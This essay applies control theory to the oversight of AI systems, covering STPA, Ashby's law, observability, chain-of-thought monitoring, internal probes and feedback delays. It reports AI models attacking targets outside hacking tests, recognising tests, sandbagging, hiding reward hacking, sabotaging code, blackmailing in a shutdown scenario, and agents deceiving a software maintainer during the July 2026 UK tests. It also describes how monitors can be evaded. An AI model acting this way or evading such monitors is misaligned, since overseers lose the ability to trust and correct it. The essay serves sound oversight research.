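Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address alignment. It lists misaligned goals among the causes of failure but offers no way to give a model better ones. It also does not help anyone decide whether to train or deploy a more capable system. It assumes the system exists and describes how to control it.

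The paper also analyses only one simple loop, in which people directly oversee a system that contains an AI, during normal operation. It leaves out AI systems that assist or replace the human controller, groups of interacting AI agents, systems that modify their own training or architecture, and people who sabotage the controls. The managers and regulators above the overseers appear only as a source of rules. Because most of the organisation is missing, the paper is a weaker test of the organisational view than its subject suggests.

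The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would fall outside this analysis because it involved many interacting agents and because it happened during a test. STPA itself can handle structures with many loops, but somebody would first have to extend the AI-specific prompts to cover them.

There is little evidence so far that the method works for AI. Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply to the chat-monitoring case, but they had designed both. They did not compare it with other methods, and they note that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard. They cite a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that the method could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Such an analysis produces a list of scenarios without probabilities, so a company can't tell from it which ones to deal with first.

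Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the framework could apply to superintelligence. They cite one encouraging precedent: analysts have used STPA on organisations, where one chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more. But they add that AI may differ from people in speed and in the scale on which it can deceive. Employees also have conflicting interests, so one may report what another hides, while thousands of copies of the same model might not report on each other.

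Barrett and colleagues suggest that modelling a future AI's control structure could help designers see if it would be uncontrollable and, if so, decide not to build it. This seems optimistic, because a diagram with an arrow labelled "shut down" from "operator" to "AI system" will look complete whether or not the command would work.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues considered the engineering definition of control too rigid for questions about society, so they propose a much broader one. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. Winning a fair lottery is not control either, because nobody can do it reliably.

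This definition is about people's ability to get what they want, which need not involve commanding anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. A person, a company or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians can set the goals. An AI system can too if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, and Chin and colleagues leave aside whether it is conscious.

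They name four conditions for being in control, and a delivery company, one of their recurring examples, can illustrate them all.

1. **It can set and reset goals.** If bad weather closes a road, the company can send the parcels another way or postpone the delivery.
2. **It has a working control loop.** The company finds out where its parcels are, decides what to do and acts, over and over again.
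3. **It has requisite variety.** It has enough ways of responding to cope with the closures, breakdowns and busy periods it will meet.
4. **Its sub-goals are aligned.** The drivers' aims fit the company's wherever the two meet. A driver who also wants to learn the guitar is no problem, as long as the practice takes place after work.

The third and fourth conditions can conflict. Drivers who may choose their own routes can deal with more surprises, but they can also use that freedom for their own purposes. Strict rules prevent this but leave drivers helpless when something unexpected happens. Chin and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people have to give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. Anyone who sets permissions for an AI agent faces a similar choice.

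Feedback control has no equivalent of the first condition. A thermostat, for example, doesn't choose its target temperature. Because Chin and colleagues include the choice of goals, they can say that a parliament too divided to pass a law has lost some control, even if every ministry carries out its instructions perfectly.

### Ashby's law with a heater

The third condition is named after a law that Ashby (1956) set out in his introduction to cybernetics. "Variety" means the number of different states or actions available. Roughly, the law is that a regulator can cancel all disturbances only if it has at least as many different responses as there are disturbances.

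Suppose the weather would leave an unheated room too cold by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 11, which makes 12 possible disturbances. The heater has three settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees.

| Unheated room would be too cold by | Best setting | Heated room is too cold by |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees | Add 0 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees |
| 4, 5, 6 or 7 degrees | Add 4 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees |
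| 8, 9, 10 or 11 degrees | Add 8 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees |

Four outcomes remain possible, and no rule for choosing the heater setting can reduce that number. With 12 disturbances and three settings, at least one setting has to serve four or more disturbances. On any one setting, each kind of weather produces a different temperature, so those disturbances lead to at least four outcomes.

In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, gives the law as an inequality:

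V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) stand for the variety of outcomes, disturbances and responses. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, subtracting varieties is equivalent to dividing the numbers of possibilities. In base 2, the heater example has a V(D) of 3.58 and a V(R) of 1.58, and the difference of 2 corresponds to a minimum of four outcomes. K stands for buffering, which absorbs some of the variety before the regulator has to act. If thick walls reduced the 12 kinds of weather to six indoors, K would be 1 and the minimum would fall to two outcomes.

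Apart from buffering, the law depends on one condition, which is that different disturbances must lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. Many useful responses break this condition. For example, a factory may have a hundred possible faults and one emergency stop that leaves the machinery safely at rest after any of them.

Ashby's law therefore doesn't rule out a few overseers with a few options controlling an AI system that could do millions of different things. If they can always stop it in time, that one response may be enough. This depends on runtime authority, because the system has to yield when someone gives the order, and on people being able to manage without the system. Once they need it to keep running and want to correct each mistake individually, the condition is more likely to hold, and a shortage of responses starts to matter.

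The law also applies only to the number of outcomes, not to which of them are acceptable. If the people in the room don't mind being 3 degrees too cold, three settings are enough. Having many settings doesn't guarantee success either. A heater with 12 settings that add from 0 to 1.1 degrees has as many responses as there are disturbances, but on the coldest day the room would still be 9.9 degrees too cold.

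Chin and colleagues would say that this weak heater lacks requisite variety. They apply that description to any shortage of capacity, such as when a thermostat checks the temperature only once a day or a fire hose doesn't reach the fire. Such shortages can cause a loss of control, but Ashby's counting argument doesn't show that they do. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, similarly criticises writers who apply the law to institutions or whole nations, calling this "more art than science".

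Chin and colleagues draw one distinction that does fit the mathematics, between intrinsic variety, which is what a system could do, and effective variety, which is what it will do in practice. If the heater had 12 suitable settings but its thermostat only ever used three of them, at least four outcomes would again remain. Similarly, a regulator that has wide legal powers but only writes letters has, for Ashby's purposes, one response.

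### Losing control when no machine gains it

Most policy definitions are about whether humans can still direct or stop an AI system. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control of things they care about if AI makes the world harder to manage or makes people less able to manage it, even if no AI system takes control of anything.

AI-generated material can make the world harder to manage. Chin and colleagues mention courts facing large amounts of fake evidence and research journals facing fake submissions. Suppose a journal's editors can check 200 papers a month properly, and submissions rise from 150 to 600. The editors can either give each paper a third of the attention it needs or leave two thirds of the papers unread. Either way, they have lost some control over what they publish, even though no AI system decides what is published.

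People also become less able to cope when they lose skills through long reliance on AI, or when a company dismisses staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them. This kind of damage doesn't require superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues say that such losses of control have long been possible.

Conversely, people can remain in control of what matters to them without directly controlling every part of the system they rely on. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep.

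These points make the definition good at describing gradual disempowerment, in which each AI system may obey its operator while people in general lose influence. It also covers victims such as Hugging Face, which lost some control over its own computers in July 2026, although directing OpenAI's agents had never been its job. A definition based only on whether the developer could direct its model would leave Hugging Face out.

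### Loss of control or ordinary failure?

This definition may be too broad. People fail to reach their goals every day, and "loss of control" would be a poor warning if it applied to minor failures such as a late parcel.

Chin and colleagues have a partial answer. A goal only has to be plausibly attainable, so people who are in control will still miss some of their goals. In their formal version, whether someone is in control depends on whether the goal is reasonable and the means are adequate, and someone can be in control without reaching the goal. A company that delivers 98% of its parcels on time has not lost control because of the other 2%. In their account, someone can also be in control of one goal and not of another. A tourist who misses a flight has lost control of that part of the journey, but can still save the holiday by booking a later flight.

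This separates loss of control from bad luck, but not from weakness or poor planning, because Chin and colleagues regard some control as lost whenever any of the four conditions fails. Their examples include a fishing net in a part of the sea with few fish and a political party that can't afford as much advertising as its rivals, which most people would call ordinary failures. They leave the required level of reliability to the context and to whoever sets the goal.

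Their first condition causes a further problem. If being in control includes the ability to replace a failed goal, people can stay in control by wanting less. As an example of resetting a goal, Chin and colleagues describe a job applicant who, after repeated rejections, gives up looking for work and claims unemployment benefits or retires early. But if AI had taken all the jobs the applicant could do, it would be strange to say that the applicant was still in control.

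They do count it as a failure when someone replaces a good goal with one that threatens a higher-level goal. Whether the applicant has lost control then depends on why the applicant wanted the job. If the higher-level goal was an income, retirement may serve it, but if it was independence from the state, claiming benefits does not. Someone has to decide which of a person's goals are higher-level, and an observer may get this wrong.

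The definition is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for classification. An organisation can use it to find which of the four conditions has failed, but it doesn't provide the threshold that a law might need for "loss of control". Chin and colleagues recognise that control comes in degrees, and ask that anyone who speaks of losing it say who has lost it and at what level. If officials followed that advice, many disputes over what counts as a loss of control would be easier to settle.

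### Could anyone control a society?

Some social theorists would reject the whole approach. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Watson and Brezovec, who build on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In this tradition, a political system or a public debate continually reproduces itself according to its own logic. An outsider can "perturb" such a system but can't instruct it, because that logic determines how the system responds. Watson and Brezovec call control a fantasy and recommend "attunement", which means intervening in ways that fit how the system already works.

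Watson and Brezovec propose attunement, in which people observe a system and shape its conditions rather than give orders. A delivery company does this when it offers drivers a bonus for punctual deliveries. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks a lot like control in their own broad sense, and they see no reason to avoid the word if such methods reliably produce the desired result.

The reply succeeds if the result is reliable, which varies from case to case. A government that raises the tax on cigarettes can expect people to smoke less, but it has much less idea what will happen when it tries to change how people argue online. The theorists go too far if they deny that anyone can steer a society in any respect, but they are right that a regulator can complete every step of a control loop without knowing where its interventions will lead. Rules for a new technology are more prone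 to this problem than a tax with decades of records.

Another objection, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), is that humans can't lose control because they never had it. This objection works only if control is all or nothing. A company never has complete control over its drivers, but it has less if they all stop answering the phone.

### Is more control always better?

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, observes that writers on AI such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell tend to assume that it is good to have as much control as possible. He questions this assumption on ethical grounds because, although people admire self-control, complete control over another person is slavery.

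Nyholm suggests that it might be bad in itself to want complete control over a robot that looks and acts like a person. But some forms of AI may be more like an extension of the user, and controlling them could then count as self-control, which is a virtue. His "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over robots and AI is clearly good.

The philosopher Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. One can support this without settling what robots are, because considerable control is often acceptable even over a human being, as when a parent stops a small child from running into the road. The wrong of slavery goes far beyond one person's ability to stop another. An overseer who can halt an AI system and restrict what it can access has far less than complete control over it. Nyholm's doubt therefore counts more against total control than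 against the safeguards most safety researchers ask for.

Chin and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their framework doesn't require control over AI. People who want to protect their savings from an AI agent can either control the agent or keep their money in a bank that the agent can't break into, and only the first option raises Nyholm's question.

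## Observability: can overseers infer what matters from what they see?

An overseer who can stop an AI system still has to know when to stop it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that we can't control what we can't see. Control theory has a more exact version of this idea called observability, which means that a system's state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs.

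People disagree about whether this definition helps anyone who monitors an AI model. Sceptics can say that calling a model "unobservable" only renames the familiar complaint that it isn't transparent, since nobody can run the rank test on a language model. People who find the concept useful can reply that "transparency" covers two different problems: overseers may have the evidence they need but not understand it, or the evidence may not contain the answer. Better analysis can help with the first problem, but the second requires a new measurement.

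Software engineers use "observability" differently, for the records a running program leaves behind. These include logs of events, measurements such as response times, and traces that follow a request from one part of a system to the next. A company whose AI agents are "fully observable" in this sense has a record of every tool they used. Kalman's property, by contrast, doesn't depend on the amount of data. The cart is observable from one position reading per step, but not from speedometer readings alone, even at a million per second.

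### What the text reveals

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* whether a language model is observable in the control-theory sense, and believe they were the first to do so. As in the studies of prompting, the state is the text, here a window of the most recent tokens. The model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one. That token is added to the window, and the oldest drops out.

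Suppose the window holds four words, and the model continues "The cat sat on" with "the mat and slept". After four steps, the window contains only words that the model has produced, so someone who saw just those four words knows the whole state. They couldn't work out how the text began, because many openings could have led to the same continuation, but they wouldn't need to if they had seen the opening too.

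The proof works for any window length and any network, provided that the model picks each token by a fixed rule. The network's internal activity is a fixed function of the text, so anyone who has the weights can recompute that as well.

The guarantee fails if users can't see part of the text. Most commercial chatbots start from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider writes and users normally don't see. Different system prompts can lead to the same visible text because picking a token discards most of the information in the scores. If the word "yes" has a probability of 60% under one system prompt and 90% under another, a model that always picks the most likely word will answer "yes" under both.

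Liu and colleagues measured how often different hidden prompts lead to identical text in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, both very small models by current standards. They combined 100 different hidden prompts, each a single token, with ordinary sentences from film reviews, and let the models write up to 100 tokens. The largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical text made up about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B.

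How well the hidden prompts could be told apart depended heavily on what the user wrote. When the researchers searched for the user prompt that best separated 1,000 hidden prompts in GPT-2, the largest group that could not be told apart fell to about 1%. Whether a better prompt could remove the remaining ambiguity is an open question. The experiments also used models that always pick the most likely token. Many chatbots choose partly at random, so someone who can ask the same question many times can estimate the probabilities and tell more of the hidden prompts apart.

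Liu and colleagues also proved that some models that pass lists of numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next are unobservable even without hidden text. The theorem doesn't show that all such models are unobservable. A related worry concerns "looped" Transformers, which run their internal activity through the same layers several times and are used in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the prospect of other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. The theorem about visible text still covers a looped model if only words pass from one step to the next, however much the model computes in between.

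### The developer already has the text

A developer can read the conversation in the logs, so the result about hidden prompts matters more to users and outside auditors. The provider could solve the problem for them by disclosing the prompt.

Knowing the cart's state is enough because the operator cares about its position and speed, and two short equations predict the rest. A language model's state is a text, but overseers want to know what goals the model pursues, if it has any, and what it will do in situations it hasn't met. The answers depend on the weights, which Liu and colleagues take as given. A developer can read both the text and the weights, which makes the model completely observable to the developer in the formal sense. But nobody knows how to tell from billions of numbers whether the model would sabotage its developer's research.

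Engineers also ask whether an observer can work out one particular quantity even if the rest of the state remains unknown, and this narrower question is more useful here. With only a speedometer, an observer can work out the cart's speed but not its position. In general, an observer can answer a question from a record only if the answer is the same for every system that could have produced that record. Overseers can apply this standard without equations by asking what else could have produced the evidence in front of them.

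### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose a company wants a model to approve expense claims of up to $500 and send larger ones to a manager. Model A does this. Model B does the same, except that a fault makes it approve every claim dated 29 February. The company tests both models on 100,000 real claims from 2025, and all their answers match because that year had no 29 February. More claims from 2025 wouldn't reveal the fault, but the company could reveal it by testing both models on an invented $900 claim dated 29 February 2028.

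Write f(x) and g(x) for the two models' answers to an input x, and T for the set of tests. If

f(x) = g(x) for every x in T

then no analysis of the test results can tell the models apart. This is almost true by definition, but it has a consequence that is easy to forget. Test results support a conclusion about untested inputs only if the evaluator assumes something about how the two are related. Without such an assumption, each untested yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible models that fit the results, so ten untested questions leave 1,024 candidates.

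The cart needs only two readings because its linear equations supply the missing assumption. Linearity also means that the observer's choice of pushes doesn't matter, because the same push changes the readings of two carts by the same amount and so can't reveal a difference that wasn't already visible. In a nonlinear system, one input may expose a difference that another doesn't, which is why Liu and colleagues learned so much more from a well-chosen prompt than from an ordinary one.

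The wording of a test's instructions can greatly change the behaviour overseers see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. An evaluator who had used only the stricter wording might have concluded that the behaviour was very rare.

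Evaluators should therefore look for inputs on which a safe model and an unsafe one would behave differently.

### Interference that the sensors can't show

Researchers who study the security of power grids, water networks and other physical control systems have similarly found that some interference is undetectable in principle. It changes the system, but the sensors show exactly what they could have shown without it. Whether such interference is possible depends on the plant, its sensors and what an intruder can affect. Engineers can check this in advance for a linear system with known equations.

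If someone lifted the cart while it was stationary and put it down ten units further along the track, a speedometer on its wheels would read zero throughout. No software could detect the move from those readings, but a position sensor would show it.

Nobody has the equations needed to calculate this result for AI, so overseers can only treat it as a warning. It suggests that before an organisation pays for a better monitor, it should ask whether any monitor with the same information could succeed. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly on a safety evaluation. The model may lack the ability, or it may be underperforming on purpose, and overseers often can't tell which from its actions alone. They need another source of evidence, and so far developers have relied mainly on the reasoning that models write down.

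### The chain of thought as a sensor

Many recent models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer or act. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

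OpenAI measures monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the tested model did. For example, the testers may add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. They show the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The monitor's score is the share of cases with the behavior that it flags, multiplied by the share of cases without the behavior that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the former and clears 90% of the latter scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing.

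Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions. But Astra's chains of thought were less informative than Sol's at most lengths. They were also often shorter, leaving out evidence the monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

The gap remained in a medical test where the question included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for each one. No monitor, however capable, can tell whether the opinion mattered if the reasoning looks the same either way. But Astra's actions and final answers were easier to judge than Sol's, partly because its answers in this test mentioned such influences more often.

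A chain of thought comes from the model under observation, unlike a position sensor, which is separate from the cart it measures. OpenAI also tested how well its models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers this a bad sign, because the more easily a model can shape its reasoning, the less overseers can trust that reasoning as evidence.

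OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is quite confident that Astra's architecture isn't responsible, and notes that the change coincides with a growing ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning. The theorem about visible text doesn't capture this change. If only words pass between steps, anyone with the full text can reconstruct Astra's state as easily as Sol's, even though Astra is harder to monitor.

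OpenAI says that its concerns about Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra respects safety limits better than Sol. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks from the chain of thought, so the lower count could mean that Astra behaves better or that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. For example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 85 for Astra and 91 for Sol.

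Those percentages are invented, and the real effect is probably smaller. Serious misbehaviour includes deleting data and switching off monitoring systems, and these actions would also appear in a record of what the model did. Better behaviour is therefore the more likely explanation for much of the drop, but overseers can't establish this from the number of flags alone.

### Models that recognise tests

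The company with the expense claims could solve its problem by inventing a claim with an unusual date. It is much harder to invent a test that a capable model can't distinguish from real use, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, and it has increased. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research tested Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. It found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

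These figures count only the suspicions that a model writes down, so a model with shorter chains of thought could recognise a test without anyone noticing. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol again after leaving out every task in which either had shown awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is sensible, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without writing it down. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to note that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

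A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its bad behaviour less informative. The AI Security Institute noted that Astra sometimes correctly identified flaws in the hacking simulation. If it attacked forbidden targets only when it had correctly concluded that they weren't real, the 12% figure would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The institute was running further experiments to find out.

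### Reading internal activity

A developer can also place a new sensor inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the "Jacobian lens", which turns internal activity into a list of words. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the final layer, both at once and later in the text, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. The averages form a matrix J. If h is the activity at a given layer, and W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activity into word scores, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

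scores = W J h

The highest-scoring words are those that the activity makes the model more likely to output at some point, whether or not it ever does. WJ serves much the same purpose as the matrix C in the cart's equations, which describes what the sensors measure. C is exact for the cart, but J is an average of approximations.

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the activity linked to such words. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test, and it had recognised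 the test before there was any written reasoning for a monitor to read.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even on a multiplication question, and never appeared for a comparison model. The other model wrote sabotaged code. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" on ordinary coding requests but no sign of a problem on non-coding requests, so the choice of inputs evidently affects what internal sensors detect as well.

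These results are impressive, but the researchers knew what the two models had learned and therefore which words to count. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model won't know which words to look for. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. The part of the model's activity that it reads holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the total. If the lens finds nothing worrying, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

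The readable part seems important. When the researchers removed it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps. If this is true of models in general, a complicated plan would be hard to carry out without leaving traces that the lens could detect. Anthropic reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

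### Theorem, guidance and analogy

The formal idea of observability does more than rename transparency, because it distinguishes evidence that overseers haven't understood from evidence that can't be used to answer their question. The sceptics are right, though, that the rank test has no use here, as they are about much of the language. How much weight the formal idea should carry depends on the claim being made.

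| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| With the whole text visible, anyone can reconstruct a text-only model's state | Theorem, if the model picks tokens by a fixed rule; it concerns the text, not the model's goals |
| Tests that give identical results can't tell two models apart | Theorem for any system, and nearly a matter of definition |
| Some interference leaves no trace in a given set of sensors | Theorem for physical systems with known equations; a warning for AI |
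| Evaluators should choose inputs on which safe and unsafe models would differ | Guidance for design |
| Overseers should ask whether the evidence could contain the answer before they build a better monitor | Guidance for design |
| A model's goals are a hidden state that overseers must estimate | Analogy |

As in the last row's analogy, overseers would like to estimate a model's goal the way Kalman's observer estimates the cart's speed, which no sensor measures directly. The observer can do this because the speed has a definite value and a known effect on the cart's next position. Nobody has defined a model's goal as a variable in this way or written down how it affects the model's output, so an observer has nothing to estimate yet.

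## Feedback: does correction arrive in time and take effect?

Overseers who can see what an AI system is doing still have to act on what they see. In the cart example, the controller based every push on the latest reading, and the motor always produced that push. The feedback loops people have built around AI models are slower and less dependable.

### Three loops that share a name

People use "feedback" for at least three loops involving AI. In one, developers train models on human ratings. In another, monitors watch models as they run so that someone can step in. In a third, companies and governments change their rules in response to incident reports.

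| Loop | Sensor | Controller | Actuator | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings in training | People who rate answers, and a reward model trained on their ratings | The learning algorithm | Changes to the model's weights | Short between updates, but a fault found after release waits for the next round of training |
| Monitoring in deployment | Automated monitors, and staff who review alerts | Staff on call, or software with authority to act | Pausing the model or cutting off its access | Minutes to days |
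| Incident reports that change rules | Developers, victims, journalists | Managers, regulators, legislators | Company rules and laws | Weeks to years |

Nosrati and colleagues divide training on human ratings into three steps. Developers train a model on text, use people's ratings to train a second model, called the reward model, and then adjust the first model by reinforcement learning. The last step uses the reward model's scores instead of direct human ratings. Because the reward model was trained on answers that people rated earlier, its scores may become less reliable as training produces new kinds of answer. Even an update that takes seconds can be based on human judgements made weeks before.

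The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect worrying behaviour and trigger automatic safeguards or human review. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

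*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported in November that a stop order on OpenAI's research systems takes at most 35 seconds to prevent further output. The whole response should take about an hour at most, nearly all of it spent on raising the alert and deciding what to do. But both figures are targets, and the hour is counted only from when a monitor detects something.

The loop that changes rules is much slower. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reports that 31 members of Congress asked OpenAI in August 2026 for details of the Hugging Face incident, including internal logs. OpenAI answered some questions on 2 September but didn't hand over the logs, so the lawmakers had only the company's own account. Congress was also considering an AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July, which would require developers of especially powerful systems to be able to suspend or shut them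 down after certain incidents. OpenAI's engineers were already building such a mechanism.

### What a delay does to a correction

Suppose that an error grows by 20% at every step if nobody intervenes. A controller subtracts k times the error, but its reading is d steps old:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − kx(t−d)

Suppose k is 0.5 and an error of 1 appears at step 0. With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 0.7, and less than 0.03 is left after ten steps. With a delay of three steps, the error grows to 1.73 before the first correction arrives. The controller then keeps subtracting after the error has reached zero, because it is still responding to old readings. The error swings to −2.78 at step 12 and to 4.66 at step 21, and the swings keep growing.

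A gentler correction would have worked. With k = 0.3 and the same delay, the error peaks at 1.77, swings to about −0.97 and dies out. The range of k that works shrinks as the delay grows:

| Delay d | Values of k for which the error dies out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 or more | None |

The lower limit is always 0.2, because the correction has to outweigh the 20% growth. The upper limit falls because a strong response to an old error overshoots.

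To see why the range closes at five steps, write a for the growth factor, here 1.2, and try a solution of the form x(t) = λᵗ. This gives

λᵈ⁺¹ − aλᵈ + k = 0

As with the eigenvalues of the cart, the error dies out only if every solution λ lies inside the unit circle. When k equals a − 1, one solution is exactly 1. Raising k a little moves that solution into the circle if d is less than 1/(a − 1), and otherwise some solution stays outside whatever k is. So a fixed k can work only if

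d < 1/(a − 1)

If an error grows by 10% per step, the controller can correct it with a delay of at most nine steps. The longest workable delay falls to four steps at 20% growth and one step at 50%. If the error doubles at every step, the controller must respond without delay.

Reacting more strongly doesn't help. With a delay of three steps, raising k from 0.5 to 1 makes the error reach about 24 by step 16, compared with about 18 without any correction.

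Even when no fixed k works, a controller that uses the growth rate and a record of its past corrections can calculate the present error from an old reading, so in principle it can cope with any delay. But the calculation also magnifies any mistake in the reading, by a factor of about 2.5 for a delay of five steps and 38 for a delay of twenty. A new disturbance also grows unopposed until the first reading of it arrives.

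These numbers don't apply to AI, because nobody has measured a growth rate for incidents with AI systems, and those incidents may not grow by a constant factor. But in AI too, faster-growing problems leave less time for correction, and reacting more strongly does not make up for reacting late.

The harm from a late correction depends on the kind of correction. Switching a system off can't overshoot as in the example, but it also can't undo what the system has already done. Overshoot is a danger when the correction adjusts something. If users complain that a model refuses too many harmless requests, and the developer loosens its rules twice while complaints about the old version are still coming in, the next version may refuse too little.

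The formula also suggests that a developer who can't shorten the delay can try to slow the problem's growth instead. In the example, cutting the growth from 20% to 10% raises the longest workable delay from four steps to nine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing training and holding back models when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. The comparison is loose, because these measures slow the growth of the models' abilities, which isn't itself an error. Still, rules written for one generation of models remain useful for longer if the next generation arrives later.

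### The UK test runs of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* gives unusually exact times for a feedback loop that had to correct real misbehaviour. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

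| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 25 to 28 July |
| Length of the most serious sequence | 34.5 hours |
| From the alert on 28 July to the start of the review | Minutes |
| From the alert to the end of all runs and the isolation of the machines | Within about an hour |
| From the alert to the resumption of most testing | About nine weeks |

The 34.5-hour figure comes from the institute's timeline in The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. Since every run had ended within about an hour of the alert, at least 33 hours of that sequence must have passed before anyone at AISI knew about it. The staff responded quickly once alerted, so halving their response time would have saved about half an hour, compared with more than 16 hours from halving the time to detection.

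AISI gives the same diagnosis. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers after the fact, through general monitoring, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The most important correction came from the maintainer, who was outside the institute's feedback loop. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

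The rate of 10 in 122 is weak evidence about ordinary use. The agents had open internet access, filters were missing, and some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. The agents weren't told not to act against outsiders, because AISI had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need this instruction. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. But a faulty task doesn't explain everything, since some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

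The incident also exposed a delay in the slowest loop. AISI had reasonably accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models. As the models improved, that access became unsafe before anyone reviewed the decision, and AISI writes that it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough.

After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and better-designed evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made these changes and could resume most testing that week. This nine-week process was too slow to have stopped the agents in July, but it may have greatly sped up the feedback loop that can stop them.

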